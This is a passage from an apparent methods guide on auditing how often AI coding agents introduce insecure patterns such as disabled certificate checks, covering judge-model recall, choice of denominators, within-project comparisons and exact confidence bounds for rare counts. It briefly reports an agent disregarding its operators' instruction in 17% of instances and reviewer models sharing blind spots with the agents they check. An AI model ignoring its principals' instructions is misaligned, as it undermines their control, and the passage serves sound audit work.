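Filtering flagged edits with a model saves time only if people don't read the ones it rejects, and some of those may be cases. Sakib and colleagues compared their two models with human verdicts on 376 file changes. The models' combined precision was 90.8% and their recall 77.5%, so they missed more than a fifth of what people found, despite a kappa of 0.79. If a judge with the same recall filtered the invented audit's six cases, and its misses were independent, it would have a 22% chance of keeping all six.

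Models don't reliably follow the written rule either. Oliveira and Fiser told their agent to ignore missing authentication, which they didn't consider a vulnerability in this setting, but the agent disregarded the instruction in 17% of instances.

A judge may also make the same errors as the model that wrote the code. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that reviewers using the same model as the agents they assess may have the same blind spots. The experiment by Bai and colleagues is consistent with this. All seven frameworks used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and some assigned it a separate reviewing role. In 87 of the 170 confirmed failures, such a reviewer let the flaw through. In one of these cases, the planning step omitted the need to confine file requests to a safe folder, the coding step followed the plan, and the reviewer checked only whether the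 program worked.

These 87 failures don't give the reviewers' miss rate, because they exclude any flaw that a reviewer caught and had repaired. They also can't show that sharing a model caused the misses, since Bai and colleagues didn't try reviewers based on a different model. For a rough comparison, Gemini kept about 85% of its own flags on a second look in the Trend Micro review, whereas Claude kept 19% of a sample of the flags that remained. The two models had different instructions, however, so the gap is only weak evidence that Gemini was repeating its own mistakes.

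Human review is fallible too. In the projects that Sakib and colleagues studied, people and automated tools together missed 60 of the 74 genuine secrets before the code was added. Those reviewers were doing routine project work, and readers who use a written rule to look for one pattern should do better.

If there are 2,000 flagged edits, people can read them all, have a model from a different developer classify them too, and recheck any edit where the classifications differ. Reading two million flagged edits once would take about 67,000 hours, so a model would have to select which ones people see. The model then acts as a second screen, and people need to read a random sample of the edits it rejects before auditors can correct the rate for its errors.

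## Choosing what to divide by

Auditors can divide the six cases in the invented audit by several totals, or denominators, and each resulting rate answers a different question.

### Four correct rates from one audit

| Divide by | Calculation | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | 6 ÷ 1,000,000 | 6 per million | How often does a single change turn off certificate checking? |
| Pull requests | 5 ÷ 100,000 | 50 per million | How often would someone who reviews whole pull requests meet a case? |
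| Repositories | 4 ÷ 2,000 | 0.2% | What share of projects received at least one case? |
| Opportunities | 6 ÷ 20,000 | 0.03% | How often does an agent turn off the checks when it works on network client code? |

All four rates are correct, but the rate per repository is more than 300 times the rate per edit. None can replace another, even after conversion. In this corpus, the rate is 50 per million pull requests. Multiplying the 6 per million edits by the average of ten edits per pull request gives 60 instead, because two of the cases are in the same pull request, which can't be determined from the rate per edit.

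Changes unrelated to safety also affect the rates differently. If the auditors followed the same 2,000 repositories for twice as long, the rate per edit would stay about the same, but the share of repositories with a case could nearly double. If agents began splitting every pull request in two, the rate per pull request would fall by about half, even though the code would be identical.

Other units have similar weaknesses. A rate per added line adjusts for the amount of code, but it favours verbose code, since an agent that takes 200 lines to do a job has half the rate of one that makes the same mistake in 100. Files suit analysers that scan one file at a time, but a file may hold ten lines or ten thousand. Commits suit tools that scan each commit, but some developers commit every few minutes and others once a day. A developer can use a rate per session to judge how likely one stretch of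 work with an agent is to leave a case behind, but only session logs show where a session begins and ends.

### Matching the count to the total

Whatever the unit, every case in the numerator must be one of the units in the denominator, and the auditors must have searched every unit in the denominator. Dividing the 853 findings of Rabbi and colleagues by their 675 pull requests would give an impossible share of 126%. The correct numerator is the 104 affected pull requests. A mismatch of units seldom gives such an obviously wrong result, so it is easy to miss.

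Dividing by flagged edits is another common error. In the invented audit, dividing 6 by 2,000 gives 0.3%, which is the screen's precision. If the auditors removed a useless keyword and the screen then flagged only 1,000 edits, the figure would double to 0.6% even though the agents had written the same code.

The denominator must also exclude code that the screen doesn't cover. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests by five agents with those by people, using the popular subset of *AIDev*. The screen looked for text patterns that suggest security weaknesses, such as hardcoded credentials (passwords or keys written directly into the code), but only in added lines of Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Of 37,623 pull requests, the analysis included the 8,933 that contained such lines. Among these, 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones matched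 a credential pattern.

Kraishan correctly divided by the analysed pull requests. Dividing by all 37,623 pull requests would have lowered the rates to about 0.2% and 0.7%. It would also have widened the gap between them from a factor of 2.4 to 3.2, because 30% of the human pull requests entered the analysis but only 23% of the agents' did.

Counting edits to documentation and generated files lowers the measured rate. Suppose 400,000 of the million edits in the invented corpus changed help texts or automatically generated files. The rate of 6 per million edits is still correct, but the rate among edits to handwritten code is 10 per million. An agent that writes more documentation will look safer than one that writes less, even if they treat certificate checks identically. Rates per line are especially sensitive to this because a single generated file can add thousands of lines.

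A study of a different outcome, how soon someone modifies code after a project merges it, shows how much such choices can matter. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests. They varied how they tracked lines, whether they kept generated files and copied third-party code, and whether they counted lines, blocks of lines or pull requests. Depending on these choices, code by the agent Devin appeared to be modified either later or sooner than human code. Few of the differences were statistically significant, but a study reporting only one set-up could have given readers either impression.

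### Opportunities

The rate per edit depends on how often an agent works on code where the pattern could occur and how often it produces the pattern there. In the invented audit, 2% of edits touch network client code and 0.03% of those are cases, which gives 6 cases per million edits. Dividing by opportunities instead of all edits measures only the second factor, which matters when comparing two groups that do different work.

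Suppose people made another million edits in similar projects, and that much more of their work involved network code:

| | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Edits to network client code | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Cases | 6 | 20 |
| Cases per million edits | 6 | 20 |
| Cases per 10,000 opportunities | 3 | 1 |

The agent turns off certificate checks less than a third as often as the people per edit, but three times as often per opportunity. If the team gave the agent the people's workload and its behaviour stayed the same, it would produce 60 cases per million edits instead of 6. The rate per edit is right for predicting cases if the agent keeps its present work, and the rate per opportunity is right for deciding whether to give it more network code.

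In practice, agents and people seem to get different work. In the pull requests that Siddiq and colleagues studied, security work was almost four times as common in those by humans as in those by agents. Audits still seldom count opportunities, because someone has to define them and then find them all.

Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, did this for architectural rules, which state which parts of a program may use which others. A rule may, for instance, forbid browser code from importing server code. Developers write these rules into the instruction files that agents read. Most of the rules concern tidy design rather than security, but the method would work equally well for a security pattern.

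The researchers extracted 184 rules from 115 projects. A language model proposed a machine-readable version of each rule, and a person reviewed it. The researchers then selected the later commits that changed at least one file covered by a rule, which they call exposed commits. Other commits could not have broken a rule, so including them would only have lowered the rate. A program checked whether each exposed commit added a forbidden import; moving an existing one did not count.

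The program flagged 30 of the 7,480 exposed commits as breaking a rule, and human review confirmed 14. Of the 1,728 exposed commits that showed traces of an agent, 5 broke a rule (0.29%), compared with 9 of the other 5,752 (0.16%). If Ghimire and Damian had divided by all commits, an agent that mostly edited documentation would have appeared compliant just because it rarely touched the files covered by the rules.

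Their definition of an opportunity is still fairly broad. A commit that fixes a typo in a covered file counts as exposed, even though it adds no import. Counting only commits that add an import would raise both rates, and would change the comparison if agents add imports more often than people do. For the invented audit, the narrowest useful definition might count only edits made after a certificate error, but a finished diff rarely shows that one occurred.

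Auditors should define an opportunity before they look for cases, and the definition must not depend on the outcome. If they counted only edits that mention `verify`, the denominator would leave out code that keeps the safe default but include code that sets `verify=False`, and the rate would be too high. They also need a rule for cases outside the definition, such as an edit to a general settings file that turns off certificate checks without touching network client code. They can widen the definition and recount the denominator, or report the case separately. If they added it only to the numerator, the rate would include a case that the denominator excludes.

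Even when opportunities are well defined, their number depends on the agent. An agent that rewrites a network client in ten small edits has ten times as many opportunities as one that does the same job in a single edit. An agent may also change network code that the task didn't require it to touch. Dividing by opportunities treats this extra exposure as fixed, even though it's part of the agent's behavior.

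### Comparing within projects

Agents and people may also work on different projects, some of which invite more cases than others. Here is an invented example in which they behave identically:

| | Agent: cases ÷ opportunities | People: cases ÷ opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 90 ÷ 9,000 (1%) | 10 ÷ 1,000 (1%) |
| Project B | 1 ÷ 1,000 (0.1%) | 9 ÷ 9,000 (0.1%) |
| Both together | 91 ÷ 10,000 (0.91%) | 19 ÷ 10,000 (0.19%) |

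In the combined figures, the agent looks almost five times as bad as the people only because most of its work was in Project A. Comparing the two groups within each project before combining the results avoids this problem.

Ghimire and Damian used the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, a standard method for this. The odds are the number of cases divided by the number of non-cases, and an odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. When cases are rare, it is nearly the same as the ratio of the two rates. For each project, let *a* and *b* be the agent's cases and non-cases, *c* and *d* the people's cases and non-cases, and *n* the total of all four. The combined ratio is

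odds ratio = sum of (*a* × *d* ÷ *n*) ÷ sum of (*b* × *c* ÷ *n*)

where each sum runs over all projects. In the invented example, both sums are about 9.81, so the ratio is 1, which correctly indicates no difference.

For the architectural rules, the within-project odds ratio was 2.6, compared with about 1.8 from the pooled rates. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.7 to 10.2, so agent-assisted commits may break rules slightly less often than others or about ten times as often. The interval is so wide because a project without a confirmed break adds zero to both sums, and only 8 of the 51 projects with both kinds of commits had one. Leaving out one project at a time gave ratios from 1.9 to 5.4. Ghimire and Damian estimate that reliably detecting a 1.8-fold difference would take about 54,000 exposed commits, seven times as many as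 they had, and they present the result as an early signal.

The choice between pooled and within-project comparisons also affected the results of the code survival study. Rahman and colleagues ran 22 analyses comparing Devin's code with human code across repositories. In 15, people or agents modified Devin's code sooner than human code. Only 3 still showed this difference after the researchers accounted for lines in the same repository changing together. When they compared code within the same repositories, no analysis showed a difference.

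Comparing within projects can't remove every difference in the work. A team may give its agent routine tasks and keep login code for experienced developers, or do the reverse. Counting opportunities within each project combines the two methods and comes closest to a fair comparison, but it leaves even fewer cases to compare.

### Do agents write safer code than people?

Two published comparisons seem to give opposite answers. Kraishan found hardcoded credentials less often in agents' pull requests than in human ones, with an odds ratio of 0.39 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.62. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues found that commits written almost entirely by agents introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by people alone. The two comparisons differ in nearly every respect:

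| | Kraishan | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 0.9% for agents, 2.2% for people | 0.47 for agents, 0.12 for people |
| Unit | Share of pull requests with at least one match | Findings per 1,000 added lines |
| Detector | Text patterns for hardcoded credentials | Semgrep's default rules for many weaknesses |
| Corpus | Popular projects, December 2024 to July 2025 | Developers who publish session logs, to September 2026 |
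| Main agent | Codex (59% of the agents' analysed pull requests) | Claude Code (about 69% of sessions) |
| Human group | Pull requests by people in projects that also received agents' pull requests | Commits in which the person wrote all the code but used an agent for other tasks |

Both results could be true of the same code. A third of the findings in *SWE-chat* came from one rule about GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automating tasks. The rule flags references to outside components by version labels that the components' owners can later point at different code. These references are in configuration files that Kraishan's screen didn't cover. Neither study had people confirm that the matches were real vulnerabilities, so both measure how often a detector reports a match.

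The mix of agents also explains some of the apparent disagreement. In Kraishan's data, 3.3% of Claude Code's pull requests matched a credential pattern, compared with 2.2% of human pull requests and 0.5% of Codex's. The Claude Code figure is weak evidence because it rests on about eight pull requests out of 241, but it is consistent with *SWE-chat*, where most of the data comes from Claude Code.

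Pull request size also affects the comparison. The median Claude Code pull request changed 495 lines and the median human one 52, so Claude Code's had far more lines that could contain a match. Kraishan searched for eight types of weakness and found at least one match in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. The study also compared matches per line and concluded that the groups were similar, with a difference of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1.

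That conclusion is stronger than the measure supports. The measure is based on which pull request has more matches per line in every possible pair of one agent and one human pull request. Over 90% of pull requests have no matches, so most pairs are ties, and the result can hardly exceed the gap between 9.5% and 4.6%, which is also about 0.05. For a rare pattern, the measure would be close to zero even if one group had ten times as many matches per line.

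The *SWE-chat* ratio depends on its denominator in a different way. Over all commits, the rate was 0.13 findings per 1,000 added lines, barely above the 0.12 for commits written by people alone. The two rates can be this close only if commits written by agents contained few of the added lines, about 3%, or at most 6% allowing for rounding. Yet agents wrote nearly all the code in 41% of sessions, and people wrote all of it in only 25%.

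The human commits must therefore have been much larger. The published rates imply that the human commits contained at least four times as many findings as the agents' commits, so dividing by sessions instead of lines would probably reverse the ranking. Some of the large human commits may have consisted of generated files or copied libraries, which would also have lowered the human rate per line, but the published rates don't show whether they did.

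Neither study counted opportunities. If agents had about a quarter as many chances per pull request to hardcode a credential as people did, the same imbalance as for security work in the audit by Siddiq and colleagues, the agents' 0.9% would correspond to a rate per opportunity about 1.6 times that of people. Nobody has measured how many chances each group had, so Kraishan's result shows that credentials turned up less often in the agents' pull requests, but not that agents handle credentials more carefully.

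### The secret-leak figures

*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026) reports that 3.2% of commits crediting Claude Code as co-author in 2025 leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% for the baseline. This comparison is widely repeated. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

The 1.5% is the average over all 1.94 billion public commits the company scanned, including AI-assisted ones. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) also describes it as the rate for all commits. It can easily be mistaken for a human-only rate because the same passage of the original report compares Claude Code's monthly rates with "human-only commits". Excluding Claude Code's commits would barely change the baseline, since they were only 0.4% of the total. The remaining commits would still not all be human-written,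 because they include work by other AI tools and by agents that left no trace.

GitGuardian's 1.5% and its 3.2% for Claude Code are probably both secrets per 100 commits, although it describes the 1.5% as the share of commits containing a secret. It counted 28.65 million new secrets in 1.94 billion commits, or 1.5 per 100 commits. The share of commits containing a secret could equal that rate only if hardly any commit leaked more than one. Claude Code's 0.4% of commits accounted for 0.9% of all leaks, which works out at about 3.3 secrets per 100 commits, close to the published 3.2%. The shares of commits with at least one secret may be lower.

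The monthly figures don't fit the yearly one either. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human baseline, and fell to the baseline of 13 by December. The yearly figure of 3.2% is 32 per 1,000, but a yearly average can't be higher than the highest month. More than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits were made in December, so the average should be about 26 per 1,000 at most. The two sets of figures must differ in what they count or which commits they include, and GitGuardian doesn't explain how.

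Commit size could account for most of the gap. From April onwards, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as the others on average, though the difference had disappeared by the end of the year. Commits with twice as many secrets and twice as many lines would have the same number of secrets per line. A company can use the higher rate to estimate leaks per commit, but it doesn't show that Claude Code is more careless with secrets than a person writing the same amount of code.

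GitGuardian also measured leaks by repository, finding at least one secret in 5.6% of public repositories and 32.2% of companies' internal ones. This sixfold gap doesn't show that developers leak six times as often at work, because a ten-year-old internal repository has had many more chances to accumulate a secret than a public one created last month. The previous year's report found a 40% higher leak rate in repositories that used AI assistants. The doubling in the 2026 edition refers to commits by one agent, so the two figures can't show whether AI-assisted leaks became more common.

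GitGuardian notes that the fall in Claude Code's rate coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025. But the rate had begun to fall before then, and the group of users changed greatly over the year as monthly commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. Better models, different users and smaller commits could each have lowered the rate.

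## Upper confidence bounds when the count is small or zero

We can calculate an upper confidence bound on the underlying rate from the six cases that the hypothetical audit found in a million edits. The bound is simplest to derive when an audit finds no cases.

### No cases

Suppose each edit has the same chance *p* of being a case, independently of the others. The chance that one edit is not a case is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* edits contain no case is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

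(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

At any higher rate, an empty audit would happen less than 5% of the time.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which needs no calculator. This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, provided the series had more than 30 patients. At 30, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula 9.5%. The rule's bound is always higher than the exact one.

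A small sample with no failures can't rule out a substantial failure rate. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) had a language model reword passages of scientific papers without changing their content. One of the two researchers then read 59 revised papers and 20 single-paragraph rewrites, and judged all of them valid. The exact upper confidence bounds on the share of invalid ones are 4.95% for the revised papers and 13.9% for the single-paragraph rewrites, so about one in seven of those rewrites could still be invalid.

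The rule also gives the audit size needed for a given claim. To bound a rate at 1 per million, auditors need about 3 million edits with no cases. If they find one case, they need 4.7 million edits in total.

### One to six cases

The Clopper–Pearson bound, proposed in 1934, also covers counts above zero. It is the rate at which the chance of finding *x* cases or fewer is exactly 5%, so any higher rate would make a count this low surprising. For *x* = 0, it is the formula above. For larger counts, it is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x*, which a spreadsheet computes with `BETA.INV(0.95, x+1, n-x)`.

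When cases are rare and *n* is large, the number of cases nearly follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the expected number of cases, *μ* = *np*. The equation is then

e^(−*μ*) × (1 + *μ* + *μ*²/2! + … + *μ*^*x*/*x*!) = 0.05

Its solution depends on *x* alone, so one short table serves every large audit. These are the values that physicists use to interpret counts of rare particle events, as listed in the Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026):

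| Cases found | Upper limit on expected cases (one-sided, 95%) | Limit ÷ cases found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | – |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 11.84 | 2.0 |

Dividing the limit by the number of edits gives the bound on the rate. For the invented audit, that is 11.84 ÷ 1,000,000, or 11.8 per million edits, about twice the observed rate. If the true rate were 11.8 per million, a million edits would contain six cases or fewer only 5% of the time.

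The same method gives a lower limit of 2.61 per million, the rate at which the audit would find six or more cases only 5% of the time. The true rate could therefore plausibly be less than half the observed rate, or twice as high.

Each extra case raises the upper bound by roughly 1.3 to 1.7, so the bound depends on how doubtful edits are classified. If two uncertain edits turned out to be cases, the total would be eight and the bound would be 14.4 per million. Under the looser rule for deciding cases, the count would be nine and the bound 15.7 per million.

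### Why the textbook interval fails

Most introductory courses teach a different formula, based on the normal distribution:

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) ÷ *n*)

where *p̂* is the observed share of cases. With no cases, *p̂* is zero, the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, it would mean that an auditor who read ten edits and found nothing had proved the pattern impossible. With one case in a million edits, the interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96 per million, and a negative rate makes no sense.

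The one-sided version replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and keeps only the upper end. Suppose the true rate is 3 per million. About 20% of audits of a million edits would then find either no cases or one, giving normal upper bounds of 0 and 2.6 per million. Both are below the true rate, so the bound would be too low in about 20% of audits, when it should be too low in at most 5%. The exact bound would be too low only when an audit found no cases, which would happen in 5% of audits.

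A larger sample doesn't reliably improve the normal interval's coverage, meaning how often the interval contains the true rate. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 observations and 79.2% with 592. When a sample contains exactly one case, the interval's upper limit is just above 0.5% with 591 observations and just below it with 592. About 15% of samples of this size contain exactly one case, and with 592 observations all of their intervals miss the true rate.

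Many textbooks attach a condition to the normal interval, such as at least five expected or observed cases. Six cases would meet that condition, but the normal bound would still be 10.0 per million instead of 11.8. Brown and colleagues found that even with five or more expected cases, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval can drop to about 87%. For any fixed sample size, coverage falls towards zero as the true rate does, because nearly every sample then contains no cases and yields the interval from 0 to 0.

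### Wilson, Jeffreys and exact limits

Statisticians have proposed several replacements. The Wilson interval still uses the normal distribution, but it tests each candidate rate with the spread that rate would produce instead of the spread estimated from the data, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the count is zero. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each rate is before anyone sees the data. It then updates the prior with the count and takes its limits from the updated distribution. The Jeffreys prior is meant to add as little information as possible.

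These are the one-sided 95% limits that each method gives for a million edits, in cases per million:

| Method | No cases | One case | Six cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 2.64 | 10.03 |
| Jeffreys | 1.92 | 3.91 | 11.18 |
| Wilson | 2.71 | 4.48 | 11.60 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 3.00 | 4.74 | 11.84 |

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40 and the Agresti–Coull interval for larger ones. At 95% confidence, Agresti–Coull amounts to adding about two cases and two non-cases to the data before applying the normal formula. They call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95%. In an audit of a million edits, for instance, the exact upper bound is never below 3.00 per million, so it always covers a true rate of 1 per million.

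That criticism has less force for an audit of rare edits. Brown and colleagues judged the methods mainly as two-sided intervals over the whole range of rates from 0 to 1, and they note that one-sided intervals behave differently. Near zero, the one-sided Jeffreys limit can fail quite often. If the true rate is 2 per million, 13.5% of audits of a million edits find nothing, and all of them would report a Jeffreys limit of 1.92 per million, which is below the true rate. With the Wilson limit, at most about 7% of audits find zero cases and report a limit below the true rate. Only the exact method keeps the failure rate at or below 5% whatever the true rate is, which is what readers of a safety bound will assume. For six cases, the exact limit is only 6% above the Jeffreys limit.

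### One-sided and two-sided limits

Statistical software often returns a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For a count of zero, the upper end solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.025, which gives about 3.7/*n* instead of 3/*n*. The interval can't miss on the low side, since no rate is below zero, so its confidence is actually 97.5%, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. Brown and colleagues consider the two-sided Jeffreys interval's upper end at zero, about 2.5/*n*, too small, and replace it with the 3.7/*n* limit.

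For six cases, the exact two-sided interval runs from 2.2 to 13.1 per million. The one-sided upper bound is 11.8, so two audits that report 13.1 and 11.8 may have found the same number of cases in samples of the same size.

Auditors should choose between a one-sided bound and a two-sided interval before they see the count. The Particle Data Group describes the problem with choosing afterwards, which physicists call flip-flopping. Suppose auditors plan to report a one-sided bound if they find nothing and a two-sided interval if they find something. If the expected number of cases is just above 3, they will find none 5% of the time, and the one-sided bound will be too low. They will find eight or more another 1.2% of the time, and the two-sided interval will be too high. The combined procedure therefore misses the expected number in about 6% of audits rather than 5%. The Feldman-Cousins method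 avoids this by using one rule for all counts. It gives an interval of 0 to 3.09 for no cases and 2.21 to 12.75 for six. If an audit only needs an upper limit, always reporting the one-sided bound is simpler.

### Reading the bound as a probability

The bound's 95% confidence level describes how the method performs over many audits. Many readers will mistake it for a 95% chance that this particular rate is below 11.8 per million, but calculating such a probability requires a prior.

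If every expected number of cases from zero upwards is treated as equally plausible beforehand, the Bayesian 95% limits are exactly those in the table of counts from 0 to 6. But the Particle Data Group notes that this prior can't represent anyone's reasonable beliefs. The Jeffreys prior, which is also meant to be neutral, lowers the limit for zero cases from 3.00 to 1.92. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts as a reason to use priors that contain real information. For certificate checks, that information might be the rate in an earlier audit of similar code. However, readers who distrust the prior will also distrust the result, so it makes sense to report the exact bound first and any Bayesian limit separately.

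*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also warns that using upper bounds as cautious estimates can lead to poor decisions later. Suppose a team has checked 10,000 edits by a new agent and found nothing, which gives a bound of 300 per million. Its old agent, the one in the invented audit, has a bound of 11.8. Choosing the agent with the lower bound would favour the old one simply because the team has checked more of its edits.

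### A bound on a complete count

The invented audit screened all million edits, so it might seem to need no bound. For one question it doesn't. If the readers' verdicts are right, the corpus contains exactly six cases that the screen can detect. (How many it can't detect is a separate problem.)

The bound applies instead to the long-run rate at which the process that generated these edits would produce such cases. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and users could have given it slightly different tasks or worded them differently, so the same agents on the same kind of work could have produced a different number of cases. Particle physicists may likewise record every event of some type in a detector during a run and still put a limit on the average number that such runs would produce, because the count in one run varies by chance.

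A report should make clear whether a result describes the edits already made or the process that produces them. "This corpus contains six detectable cases" describes past edits and needs no confidence level. "Agents of this kind produce fewer than 11.8 detectable cases per million edits" describes the process, so it does need one, and it holds only for the same mix of agents, model versions and projects.

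The upper bound applies to the long-run rate. Even if that rate stays the same, next month's count will vary by chance, so the upper limit for that count is higher than the bound. After six cases in one million edits, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 11.8 per million, but the 95% upper limit for the number of cases in the next million edits is 14. If there were no cases in the first million, the limit for the next million is 4. Finding 13 cases in the next million after an initial six would therefore exceed the bound of 11.8, but it isn't good evidence that the agents have become worse.

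The edits can have different chances of being cases. If the chance is high for network code and nearly zero for help texts, the total still nearly follows a Poisson distribution, and the bound applies to the average chance. But the edits must be independent, and in a corpus of software projects they rarely are.

### Testing for independence

If an agent turns off certificate checks in one file, it may do the same in other files in the same pull request. A project may also have an insecure helper function that the agent copies repeatedly. Cases then occur in groups, so a million edits provide less evidence than a million independent trials.

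Auditors can test for clustering by counting the repositories that contain cases. The six cases in the invented audit are in only four of the 2,000 repositories. If each repository had 500 edits and the cases were distributed at random, the chance of finding them in four or fewer repositories would be about 1 in 60,000. Even if only 200 of the repositories contained network client code, the chance would be about 1 in 600. The cases are therefore clustered, and the bound of 11.8 per million is too low. In a real corpus, auditors should use the actual repository sizes in this calculation, since a few large repositories can make cases look clustered when they are not.

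One remedy is to count groups instead of single items. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *VeRA*, in an audit of mathematics problems. A language model had turned each of 149 competition problems into a small program that generates new versions of the problem and computes their answers. Experts solved 209 of the new versions and found no errors. If the 209 are treated as independent, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.4%. But versions from the same program share its mistakes, so Cheng and colleagues also counted all versions from one program as a single item, which gives 149 items and a bound of 2.0%. They excluded another 11 problems that only repeated the original, because these provided no evidence about new versions.

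The two bounds are close because no family supplied more than two versions. With hundreds of edits from each repository, the gap can be far larger. Counting each repository once in the invented audit gives 4 out of 2,000, with an upper bound of 0.46% of repositories. This bound is valid, but it does not apply to the rate per edit.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians keep the smaller unit and correct for clustering with the design effect. Let *m* be the number of edits per repository and *ρ* the correlation between two edits in the same repository. If *v* is the variance of a single edit's result (1 for a case, 0 otherwise), the variance of a repository's total is *mv* for the edits themselves plus *m*(*m* − 1)*ρv* for all the pairs. This is larger than the variance for independent edits by a factor of

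design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Dividing the number of edits by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent edits that would be equally informative. With 500 edits per repository and a correlation of only 0.01 between edits in the same repository, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.01 = 5.99, so a million edits are as informative as about 167,000 independent ones.

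If the audit had found no cases, the bound would rise from 3 to 18 per million. For six cases, a common approach is to scale down the count along with the sample size, so that six cases in a million become one effective case in 167,000. The table gives 4.74 for one case, so the bound is 4.74 ÷ 167,000, or about 28 per million, more than twice the uncorrected 11.8.

A correlation of 0.01 is strong for a rare pattern. If one edit is a case, each other edit in the same repository has about a 1% chance of being one too, so an average case would have five others in its repository. In the invented audit, suppose one repository contains three of the six cases and three other repositories contain one each. The three grouped cases each have two others in their repository and the remaining three have none, so the average is one rather than five. The design effect is then 2, the six cases count as three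 in 500,000 edits, and the bound becomes 7.75 ÷ 500,000, or 15.5 per million. Four affected repositories are too few to estimate the correlation reliably, so auditors should report the bound for a range of correlations.

An audit that finds no cases can't estimate the correlation. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) compares methods that calculate the effective sample size from the data. When there are no positive results, this calculation fails, so the methods use the full sample size instead. Software that works this way will report an upper bound of 3 per million when an audit finds no cases in a million edits, however clustered the pattern is. Auditors therefore have to take the correlation from another source, such as a similar but more common pattern in the same corpus.

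In the study of hidden text on GitHub, one account posted 11 of the 32 attacks found among 95.1 million issues and pull requests. If all 32 were independent, the upper bound on the attack rate would be one in 2.2 million. Treating the 11 as a cluster and the other 21 as independent gives a design effect of about 4.4 and raises the bound to one in 1.6 million.

Edits are still correlated after correcting by repository, because all edits by one model version share that model's tendencies. An update that makes the model more likely to mishandle certificates would affect thousands of repositories at once. However many edits auditors have from the old version, they need data from several versions to estimate how much versions differ.

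### Patterns chosen after seeing the data

The 5% error rate also requires that the auditors choose the pattern before they know its count. Suppose they search the same corpus for 20 patterns, each with a true rate just above 3 per million. Each pattern has a nearly 5% chance of not appearing. If the patterns occur independently, the chance that at least one is absent is about 64%. If the auditors then pick an absent pattern and report that its rate is below 3 per million, they will be wrong every time, even though the formula and the count are correct.

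Choosing a conspicuous pattern causes the opposite error. Auditors may start looking for disabled certificate checks because they happened to find one in the corpus. That case guarantees a count of at least one, however rare the pattern is. The upper bound remains conservative, but the estimated rate and the lower limit tend to be too high.

The cleanest solution is to write down the definition before searching. If the auditors need to explore first, they can look for patterns in one half of the corpus and count them in the other. They should split the corpus by repository so that related edits stay in the same half. Counting in only half the corpus weakens the bound. If the auditors find no cases, the upper bound is 6 per million with 500,000 edits, instead of 3 per million with the full million.

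### Many patterns at once

Even if the auditors chose all 20 patterns in advance and report every result, about one in 20 of the bounds can be too low. This is acceptable if readers use each bound separately. Claiming that all 20 rates are below their bounds requires higher bounds.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of patterns. Each of the 20 bounds then has an error rate of 0.25%. For a pattern with no cases, the limit rises from 3.0 expected cases to −ln 0.0025 = 6.0, and for a pattern with six cases, it rises from 11.8 to 16.7. The limit grows slowly with the number of patterns, and with 100 patterns it is 7.6 for a pattern with no cases.

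Yang and Wang show how to keep such claims separate in a report. They fixed four tests in advance and adjusted them with Holm's procedure, a refinement of Bonferroni's that keeps the chance of any false positive among the four at 5%. They left later analyses out of this group, and they state that their confidence intervals hold individually but not jointly.

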